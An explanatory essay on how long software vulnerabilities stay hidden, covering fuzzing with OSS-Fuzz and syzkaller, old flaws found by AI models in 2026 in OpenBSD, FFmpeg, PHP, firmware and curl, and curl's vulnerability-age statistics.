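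1. Start with a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image library.
2. Pick one and mutate it, for instance by flipping a bit or adding one to a number.
3. Run the program on the result and record which code it ran.
4. If something went wrong, report the input. If nothing did but the input reached new code, add it to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2.

Keeping the inputs that reach new code lets the fuzzer pass checks one at a time. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one by one, each correct byte makes it run more code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and only has to guess the next byte. That takes about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, if the fuzzer changes the right byte each time.

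The fuzzer also needs a test harness, a short function that developers write to pass the fuzzer's bytes to the code they want to test.

Finally, the fuzzer needs a sign that something has gone wrong, and many memory errors give none. Sanitizers add checks that stop the program when an error occurs, which *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes as injecting assertions. Boeck used one of them, AddressSanitizer, to find Heartbleed again. Others catch integer overflows, some race conditions and the use of uninitialized memory.

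### OSS-Fuzz and syzkaller

Google started OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects continuously and for free. Five months later, it covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. It covered 1,320 projects that August, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026).

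OSS-Fuzz normally builds each project from its latest code once a day. When an input crashes the project, the system checks that the bug is new and trims the input to the part that causes the crash. It then runs that input on older versions, halving the range each time, to find when the crash first appeared. The developers receive a private report, which becomes public after a fix or after 90 days.

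The fuzzer syzkaller does similar work for operating-system kernels. Its inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. By 2022, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller found, according to Alexopoulos and colleagues.

### Five days or 324 days

Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects by October 2020. OSS-Fuzz detected the bugs a median of five days after they were introduced, and developers took a median of 5.3 more days to fix them.

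*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023), a later study, found a much longer median of 324 days from introduction to fix, although developers responded within a median of two days once OSS-Fuzz had detected the bug. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they date a bug's introduction. Ding and Le Goues used the date from OSS-Fuzz's own search, which cannot go back further than the versions it has built, so a ten-year-old bug in a project that joined OSS-Fuzz last month would look at most a month old. Keller and colleagues traced each fix back through the project's whole history with a version of the SZZ algorithm.

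Of the bugs that could be traced, 47 per cent were older than the first bug OSS-Fuzz reported in the same project. The 324-day figure is rough because SZZ makes many mistakes and fewer than a fifth of the collected reports could be traced. But it includes the backlog of old bugs, which the five-day figure largely obscures. The five-day figure is a better guide to how soon OSS-Fuzz catches a new bug that it is able to detect.

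The first fuzzing sessions after a project joins reveal a backlog of bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects, most of which had one session a day. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of projects. The share fell to 20 per cent in the second session and below 5 per cent by the 26th, then settled at around 2.2 per cent. At that rate, a project fuzzed daily has about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

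Keller and colleagues found that OSS-Fuzz reported fewer bugs over time in 94.6 per cent of projects. When they left out bugs they had dated to before fuzzing began, only 51.9 per cent of projects showed a decline, about what chance would give, so the overall decline does not mean that programmers are making fewer mistakes.

Other bugs in the same projects last for years. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerabilities lasted an average of three years in FFmpeg and seven in OpenSSL, both of which OSS-Fuzz tests. Developers had fixed some of these before OSS-Fuzz existed, so the averages are not a fair test of it. In Qu's more recent figures for the kernel, 60 per cent of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025 were at most two years old, but 6.5 per cent were more than ten. Those old bugs had been in the kernel for almost all the time since syzkaller's release in 2015.

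### Does fuzzing clear the backlog?

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether fuzzing had changed how long vulnerabilities last. They expected average lifetimes to surge at first, as fuzzers uncovered very old bugs, and then to fall considerably, as fuzzers began to catch new bugs soon after they were introduced. Fuzzing of open-source code became common around 2016, so they looked at kernel vulnerabilities fixed between 2011 and 2020, comparing memory errors, the usual targets of fuzzing, with all other types.

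There was no surge and no fall, and the two groups followed much the same trend.

The history of the kernel's USB code suggests that the surge Alexopoulos and colleagues expected may be spread over many years, because each new fuzzing technique uncovers old bugs that the previous ones missed. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of USB vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, after he resumed the project. Peng and Payer then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices, and it found more vulnerabilities in kernel versions that were already extensively fuzzed. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with a known origin in the study were USB bugs that syzkaller had found after about 13 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that fuzzing a complex system is never a one-off task.

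They also point out that most bugs found by fuzzers never receive a CVE, either because developers fix them before the next release or because nobody has worked out whether they affect security. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of their 23,907 bugs to a CVE.

This second explanation seems enough to hide a large effect. A new bug that a fuzzer catches within five days seldom enters the average, while a 13-year-old bug it uncovers is in many released versions and is more likely to get a CVE. Fuzzing could therefore shorten the lives of most bugs while the average in CVE data stays the same or even rises. The comparison group is also imperfect, because fuzzers find some race conditions and other bugs that are not memory errors. The test is good evidence that the kernel still had old memory bugs in 2020 despite fuzzing, but weak evidence about how much fuzzing had helped.

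### Where fuzzers get stuck

A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that no harness reaches. Shirai and colleagues found that the code of the encryption library Mbed TLS grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports, while the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed. Much of the new code was presumably never fuzzed. They cite a study in which harness design accounted for 61.7 per cent of the obstacles to further coverage. New code also goes untested when a build fails, because OSS-Fuzz then has no new version to test. Kato and colleagues cite a build failure rate of about 9.4 per cent.

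Known bugs can also keep a fuzzer from finding new ones. If a bug crashes the program on most inputs, the fuzzer seldom reaches the code beyond it. Ding and Le Goues found that developers took a median of 12 days to fix such bugs, compared with 4 days for others.

Fuzzers can get stuck on inputs with a strict structure. The four-byte example worked because each correct byte led to new code. Many file formats also include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, and the program rejects the file if the checksum does not match. Almost any mutation makes the checksum wrong, and a nearly correct checksum reaches no more code than any other wrong one. Developers can write a harness that skips the check or corrects the checksum, but they first have to notice that the fuzzer is stuck.

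Other bugs appear only after a long series of steps. Qu writes that syzkaller is good at testing system calls but struggles with stateful network protocols. To fuzz netfilter well, it would have to send valid packets in an order that takes a connection through particular states. The nineteen-year leak required the kernel to stop twice at the same connection while listing connections. A fuzzer could run every line involved without causing that. Race conditions can be missed in a similar way, because a sanitizer can report only the races that happen during the runs it monitors.

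Coverage also records little about which values a line has handled, and fuzzers missed at least one old FFmpeg bug in code they had run many times. Coverage usually doesn't count how often a loop repeats, either. Ding and Le Goues think this may be why OSS-Fuzz took a median of 32 days to detect inputs that make a program run too long.

Finally, fuzzers miss wrong results that do not crash the program, unless someone has written a check for the correct result. A run that triggered the Log4j flaw would also have looked normal.

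Keller and colleagues tried to measure this gap. Only 9.2 per cent of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they compared were of the same type as a published vulnerability in the same project, and they concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive. Their conclusion is probably right, but the figure is the share of fuzzer finds that resemble known vulnerabilities, not the share of vulnerabilities that a fuzzer could find, which might be much higher or lower.

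### The cost of the next bug

Running a fuzzer on more machines may uncover few additional bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 programs and found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find one more bug in the same time, a tester might need to double the number of machines, and double it again for the next.

Suppose one machine finds ten bugs in a day and each doubling adds one:

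| Machines | Bugs found in a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 32 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 20 |
| 1,048,576 | 30 |

One machine can find the first ten bugs, but finding the next twenty takes a million machines. If those million machines worked together perfectly, they would find the first ten in less than a tenth of a second.

The likely reason is that bugs vary widely in how often they cause failures, as Adams found at IBM. In the invented program with 40 bugs, each tenfold increase in testing after the first year likewise revealed only ten more.

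Böhme and Falk assumed that many machines would find in a minute what one machine finds in many minutes, rather than running thousands of machines. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so real fuzzing would need more computing power than they estimated. Most of their data measure new code reached rather than bugs found, and results varied between programs. For the network analyser Wireshark, going from 8 machines to 64 reached no more code, while for the library libxml2 discoveries sped up again partway through.

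Whoever fuzzes first has an advantage, because each further set of bugs takes many more machines to find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more on 25,000 machines, then finds five more critical bugs on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five. But an attacker who writes a better harness can avoid most of that increase, much as each new USB campaign found bugs that the earlier ones had missed.

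Projects can also save machine time by choosing when to fuzz. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict the days on which developers had introduced a vulnerability, which were 347 of the 15,210 days in their data. They then simulated running extra fuzzing sessions after the days the model flagged. Each vulnerability caught took about 92 extra sessions when the number of sessions depended on how many lines had changed, and about 172 when every flagged day got the same typical number.

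### What a quiet run shows

The time since a fuzzer last found something is a poor measure of its progress, though testers often use it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, AFL's most recent discovery of a new path through the code was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours, the most recent was only 31 seconds old, although new paths had become much rarer by then.

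Böhme proposed a better measure from ecology. A biologist who collects insects in a rainforest cannot count the species that are still missing from the collection, but the species caught exactly once give a clue. If there are many of them, the next insect may well belong to a new species. If the biologist has caught nearly every species many times, it probably won't. For a fuzzer, the paths are the species and the inputs are the insects:

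chance that the next input finds a new path ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of them has taken. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had been taken exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, it was 95 ÷ 124.8 million, or about 1 in 1.3 million.

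An input that crashes the program for a new reason also counts as a discovery, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, call the chance of any discovery the discovery probability and the chance of a new bug the residual risk. The residual risk is probably much lower, since most new paths contain no bug. AFL ran 973 million inputs that week without a crash.

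AFL ran about 1,400 inputs a second, so even if each had only a 1 in 1.3 million chance of finding a new path, it would still find one every 15 minutes on average.

The estimates can also be too optimistic. A related formula uses the numbers of paths seen once and twice to estimate how many paths the fuzzer could ever find. After one day, it implied a total of about 5,200, of which AFL had found 98 per cent. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. One likely cause is adaptive bias, described in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021). The simple method assumes that the chance of finding a particular bug stays the same, but that chance rises as a coverage-guided fuzzer collects inputs that reach further into the program. The paper develops estimators that allow for this.

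All these estimates cover only the inputs that one fuzzer can produce with a given harness and set of starting files. With Böhme's method, Boeck could have estimated how likely his fuzzer was to find anything new in the latest OpenSSL if he left it running, but he would not have known whether there were bugs in code that his harness never called.

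## Decades-old vulnerabilities found by AI models

In 2026, people using AI models found thousands of vulnerabilities, some more than twenty years old, in software that others had fuzzed and reviewed for years. A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code millions of times without supplying the one value that makes it fail, while an AI model can read the line, work out which value might make it fail, and test it.

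### From SQLite to Mythos Preview

The first well-known successes did not involve old flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a widely used database. The maintainers fixed it before release. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' programs searched open-source code for flaws and repaired them without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws that the programs found, but some were real.

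The old flaws began to surface in large numbers with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and had not specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at a possible vulnerability and ran the program to check. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same bug, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files that the model rated most likely to have bugs. Another copy then reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones.

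The model also ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused about 250 to 275 mild crashes and never gained full control.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available.

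### The OpenBSD bug

The oldest flaw in the April announcement was in OpenBSD's networking code. Computers number the bytes they send over a connection, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. In 1998, OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiver confirm, for example, bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender repeats only 11 to 14. The sender keeps a list of these missing ranges, called holes. A new acknowledgement can delete a hole or add one to the end of the list.

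The code contained two mistakes:

- It checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
- If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to the one it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. This seemed impossible, because the range would have to start both before the hole and after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is beyond the hole.

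An integer overflow made it possible. The byte numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other, which is like measuring the shorter way round the clock. Suppose the hole starts at 12 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 2. A range that starts at 7 is five hours before 12 and also five hours after 2, so it meets both conditions. Real connections never use numbers so far apart, but the first mistake let an attacker send a range that did.

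A reviewer who noticed the missing check could reasonably have dismissed it, and one who noticed the faulty list operation could have argued that nothing would ever trigger it. Seeing the danger required considering both mistakes together with the arithmetic.

Fuzzing would not easily have found the bug either. A fuzzer would have had to open a connection, leave exactly one hole, and then choose a start from a narrow range. If the hole's start and the highest acknowledged byte were 10,000 bytes apart, only about one random start in 430,000 would work. A near miss would probably run no new code, so the fuzzer would have no signal that it was close.

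The bug was in OpenBSD for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but nobody reported it, so it is not in their data.

Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

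### The FFmpeg bug

Mythos Preview also found the FFmpeg flaw mentioned earlier, which has two possible introduction dates. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices and each slice into small blocks. To smooth the edge of a block, FFmpeg sometimes needs the block next to it, but only if both are in the same slice, so it keeps a table of each block's slice.

The table's entries have 16 bits, and FFmpeg used the highest possible value, 65,535, to mean "no slice yet". But the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as a neighbouring block in the same slice and writes outside its memory.

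The mistake dates from 2003, when a developer added H.264 to FFmpeg, but it became a vulnerability only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Anthropic counts from 2010 and gives its age as 16 years. Counting from 2003 would make it 23.

Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so ordinary use never caused a failure. Fuzzers had run the faulty code 5 million times, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, but a fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to build a valid frame with 65,536 slices. Coverage feedback didn't guide fuzzers toward such a frame either, because the same lines run whether the slice number is 3 or 60,000.

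This flaw is better evidence of the model's skill than of danger to users. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found other flaws in several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, and the developers fixed three of the vulnerabilities in version 8.1.

### Old flaws in PHP, firmware and laboratories

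Other groups soon announced old flaws. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes one in PHP's unserialize function, which rebuilds stored data from text. The function keeps a table of the values it has read so that later parts of the text can refer back to them. If a program's own code runs partway through and calls the function again, PHP should give the second call a separate table. PHP did this everywhere except in one place, where the safeguard had been missing since version 5.1 in 2005. There, the two calls could share a table, and PHP could end up using memory it had already freed.

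Researchers had already found dozens of flaws in this function, and fixes in 2015 corrected similar mistakes one by one but left this one in place. In August 2017, the PHP project stopped treating memory errors in the function as security vulnerabilities, reasoning that programmers should never give it text from untrusted sources. That may have given researchers less reason to look. The group that found the flaw had Claude study about 20 old security advisories and list the kinds of mistake to look for. An attack over the internet would work only on a program with an unusual piece of code, which the group had not found in any real program.

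Two more PHP flaws, made public in October 2026, were much more serious because they let attackers take over a web server without a password. Researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the flaws had existed for decades but gives no exact dates.

Google and Anthropic separately found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that the code for starting a machine over a network miscalculated a length, so an oversized error message could overflow a fixed-size block of memory. Google's team found the flaw in May with its Gemini models, and Anthropic found it in September with an unreleased model that had only the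 source code.

Early reports gave the flaw's age as 16 years, counting from November 2010, when a developer carried the mistake into the code for a newer network standard. Both companies later traced it to April 2008. The code had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, but that cannot explain why the flaw went undiscovered for the first fifteen years. Researchers had also examined the same package and disclosed nine other flaws in January 2024. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), the fix could take months to reach deployed machines because each manufacturer has to issue its own update.

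The oldest of these finds was in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other scientific equipment. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that an AI system called Cipher found four flaws in under four hours. He adds that laboratories may go years without updating EPICS because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments.

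The table also includes a FreeBSD flaw that VentureBeat lists and an OpenBSD flaw that OpenAI found, according to The Hacker News (2026).

| Software | Age in years | AI system or company |
|---|---|---|
| EPICS (four flaws) | 14.5 to 31.5 | Cipher |
| OpenBSD, selective acknowledgement | 27 | Mythos Preview |
| OpenBSD, semaphores | 23 | OpenAI |
| PHP, unserialize | 21 | Claude |
| EDK II | 18 | Gemini and an unreleased Anthropic model |
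| FreeBSD, network file server | 17 | Mythos Preview |
| FFmpeg, H.264 | 16 or 23 | Mythos Preview |

### What the ages show

Companies chose to announce these flaws, and older flaws make better announcements. No company appears to have published the ages of all the flaws it has found. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists counts of its own finds but not their ages.

A large search should turn up a few very old flaws even if most are fairly young. On the curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted to vulnerability lifetimes, with its mean of about four years, the share that last at least 27 years is:

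e^(−9,862 ÷ 1,501) = 0.14 per cent

Among 1,000 such vulnerabilities, about 88 would be at least ten years old, and one or two would be at least 27. These estimates come from a curve that is unreliable for such long lifetimes. Even so, the OpenBSD bug does not show that AI models find older flaws than people do. Carlini and colleagues also write that many of their finds are ten or twenty years old, but "many" out of thousands could still be fewer than one in ten.

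A full list of ages would also need careful interpretation, because the first thorough search of a program finds flaws from its whole history. Suppose programmers introduce ten flaws a year, of which nine surface within a year and one is too hard for existing methods to find. After 20 years, somebody uses a new tool that finds every remaining flaw. These are the 20 hard flaws, which are ten years old on average, and up to nine recent easy ones. Their average age is about seven years, although nine in ten of all the flaws surfaced within a year. A second search a year later would find only flaws less than a year old.

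### From candidates to patches

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from dashboard counts that Coopersmith shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the same dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
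|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed flaws that were real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

A high share of the reviewed candidates were real flaws, but this may not hold for the tens of thousands that nobody has reviewed, because the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, experts agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but of the 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed only 62.4 per cent as that serious.

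Human review is slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes it as the bottleneck and introduces a scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. Maintainers then have to check the findings themselves, and the maintainers of the download tool curl rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports.

Patching is slower still. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, some maintainers patch silently, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. The age of the reports no longer explains much. By November, more than five months later, 629 patches were known. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 per cent of those flaws. Silent patches and false reports could account for some of the rest.

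VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, far fewer than the dashboard's 629. The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the truth, because the 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which shows details for only a fifth of them. VulnCheck also linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low.

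Companies can patch their own code faster because they do not have to wait for volunteers or arrange disclosure. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

These delays affect how long flaws stay hidden. About 33,000 of the November candidates had not reached the maintainers, so the real flaws among them were still latent unless the maintainers had learned of them some other way. Others may find the same flaws in the meantime. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws reported from January 2027, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)).

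### How dangerous the flaws are

For several years, each Linux kernel release fixed about 500 CVEs. The number rose to about 1,000 in Linux 7.0 and passed 1,500 in Linux 7.2, according to TechSpot (2026), which also gives the current number as nearly 2,000. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The count can make the problem sound worse than it is, because most of these CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and old features.

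Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. According to Kovacs's (2026) summary in *Google*, vulnerabilities found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Both results could be true, since the kernel is one project with an unusually broad definition of a CVE.

Attackers seem to have exploited few of the new finds so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs that it linked to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similarly low share for AI-found vulnerabilities in general. These figures suggest that early fears of a wave of attacks were exaggerated. However, attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities of any kind, and the new finds had been public for a few months at most.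 Like data on lifetimes, the data are right-censored, because some attacks may come later.

### Can the supply run out?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best-known optimist about defenders' prospects. It fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, then 271 in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos Preview. In a post titled "The zero-days are numbered", which LWN's *Firefox* (2026) quotes, Mozilla argued that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding a single flaw, while defenders could not afford to look for every flaw that way. It argued that if a machine can cheaply find everything an expert can, defenders can work through the whole backlog. Mozilla said that an elite researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, and it expected this to remain true because Firefox was designed for people to understand.

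Readers of LWN pointed out that the two models had not searched the same version under the same conditions, and that Mozilla had not said how many reports it rejected. The jump from 22 to 271 is also a problem for Mozilla's argument. A program that never changes must contain a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows how many. The first 22 were a very poor guide to how many remained, and the 271 may be too. New fuzzing techniques had likewise kept finding old flaws in the kernel's USB code.

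A better test would be to search the same program repeatedly, each time with a stronger model. If the backlog is running out, each search should find fewer and younger flaws. The kernel's CVE counts are still rising, but many more people are now searching it. In 2026, its maintainers also reduced the backlog without searching for flaws, by deleting a batch of old drivers and all of the code for ISDN, an old telephone technology. Together, the deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs.

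New code and fixes also introduce vulnerabilities, as the fix that caused the nineteen-year netfilter leak did. Thousands of hurried patches will probably introduce some more. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually benefit most, because they can use these models to check code before they release it. Big Sleep provided an early example when it found a flaw in SQLite before release.

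## Thirty years of vulnerability ages in curl

The maintainers of curl publish the age of every vulnerability they confirm, so anyone can check whether new searches of its code are finding younger ones. curl is a free tool for transferring files over the internet, and other programs can use its code as a library, libcurl. It grew out of a download tool of about a hundred lines that a Brazilian student posted in November 1996, and it now has about 176,000 lines of C code. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in products ranging from phones to cars.

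### How old the flaws are

Stenberg (2025) explains in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers trace each confirmed vulnerability to the first release that contained it and, for vulnerabilities from recent decades, to the exact commit. This takes him a lot of time, but the dates should be much more accurate than those from an SZZ program.

These ages can still be wrong. In December 2024, Stenberg announced in *A twenty-five years old curl bug* that a flaw had apparently lasted a record 9,039 days, or almost 25 years. He withdrew the claim in January 2025, after testing more of the old versions and finding that the bug had entered the code much later.

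The table gives the ages of all known curl vulnerabilities at five dates. The figures come from Stenberg's posts and curl's *Project status dashboard*. The withdrawn age hardly affects the 2024 median, because it was only one of 161.

| Date | Known vulnerabilities | Median age (years) | Average age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 161 | 7.1 | – |
| July 2025 | 167 | about 6 | about 8 |
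| January 2026 | 176 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| March 2026 | 180 | – | 8 |
| June 2026 | 206 | over 6 | over 8 |

These ages are about twice the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found across eleven projects, but close to their figure for OpenSSL, another old networking library in C.

The record soon reached 25 years after all. In March 2026 Stenberg, posting as bagder, reported a flaw that had lasted 24.97 years. In June the maintainers fixed another that dated from version 7.7, released on 22 March 2001. Counting back 24.97 years from the March 2026 release also leads to version 7.7, so both flaws seem to have reached users on the same day. By late June, even the twentieth-oldest flaw on curl's list had lasted more than twenty years, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 26 June 2026.

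### A connection that curl should not have reused

The flaw fixed in June was in how libcurl reuses connections. Opening an encrypted connection takes time, so libcurl keeps connections open after a transfer and reuses one if its settings match those of the next transfer. Some servers require a connecting program to prove its identity with a certificate and a private key. curl's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) explains that libcurl did not compare some of the settings for this proof, particularly those for the private key. If a program changed its key between two transfers, libcurl could send the second over a connection opened with the first key, and the server would probably treat it as coming from the old identity.

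The March bug was the same kind of flaw. Vulners' *CVE-2026-3784* describes how libcurl could reuse a connection through a proxy, an intermediate server, without checking that the login details matched.

In November 2024, an average of more than nine machines were running curl's tests at any moment. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it since July 2017, and outside firms had audited it several times.

None of this was likely to expose the certificate flaw. Both transfers succeed without a memory error, so a fuzzer has nothing to report. A test would have to make two transfers to the same server with different keys, then check which identity the server received. Most programs presumably use one key throughout. Reviewers had to notice that a comparison was missing, as with Heartbleed's missing length check. The maintainers had addressed a similar flaw in 2022, but the comparison still omitted some settings.

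### A test for how many bugs are left

In *Approaching zero bugs*, published on 30 April 2026, Stenberg proposed using the ages of newly reported vulnerabilities to judge whether a project was running out of bugs. If tools could find nearly every flaw, the old ones would soon be fixed and new reports would cover only recently introduced ones. The average and median ages would fall, and developers would have fewer bugs to fix. Neither the ages nor the number of fixes had begun to fall in curl's data, so he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He acknowledged that data from a single project are very weak evidence.

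His graph showed averages over all the vulnerabilities in curl's history, which change slowly. If 188 flaws average eight years and the next 18 are all brand new, the average is still 7.3 years (188 × 8 ÷ 206). The ages of the new finds alone are more informative, and in June Stenberg restated the test using those ages.

A rough estimate from the table above suggests that the 30 flaws added between January and June were slightly older on average than the earlier ones. In January, 176 flaws averaged 7.85 years, for a combined age of 1,382 years. In June, 206 flaws averaged at least 8 years, for a combined age of at least 1,648 years. The 30 added flaws account for the difference of at least 266 years, an average of at least 8.9 years.

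According to curl's vulnerability data, at least four of the 22 vulnerabilities that the maintainers fixed in October were more than 16 years old, and one of them dated from 2003.

But ages can stay high even when few flaws remain. Suppose a program has 160 old flaws, all 12 years old, and searchers find half of the remaining ones each year. Programmers also add five new flaws a year, which tools catch immediately.

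| Year | Old flaws found | New flaws found | Average age of finds (years) | Old flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 11.3 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 11.6 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 | 5 |

After three years, searchers have found 140 of the 160 old flaws. The average age of the flaws they find has hardly changed, because the remaining old flaws get a year older every year and searchers still find more of them than new ones. The number of flaws found each year falls much sooner than their average age, from 85 in the first year to 25 in the third.

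Stenberg's other sign, the number of fixes, would therefore change earlier, but it is reliable only if people search equally hard every year. People searched much harder in 2026. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

The test could also give false reassurance. If tools check every new commit, they will keep finding young flaws, and the ages will fall even if the code still contains many old flaws that the tools can't detect.

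Nobody knows how long the backlog will take to clear. By October 2025 the maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from the AI tools of two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, and about 15 per cent were real problems. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025 that he thought they had mostly done the easy fixes and saw "a diminishing return". The maintainers published nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025, but by November 2026 they had confirmed 81 that year. In June 2026 Stenberg was convinced the flood of reports would end eventually, but could not say whether that would take six months or four years.

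### The searches of 2026

The most publicised search found one vulnerability, of low severity. On 6 May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a first scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which someone else had run for him. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers agreed with only one. They judged another to be an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan also found about twenty other bugs.

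Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bugfixes in the previous eight to ten months. He noted that those tools had easier bugs to find because they came first.

His post about the scan attracted more researchers to curl. The next release, on 24 June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE (2026) had found six of the 18, including the 25-year-old certificate flaw. It reported that flaw a week after the Mythos scan, even though the scan's report had listed connection reuse among the areas covered. A report that a model has searched an area is therefore poor evidence that no bugs remain there.

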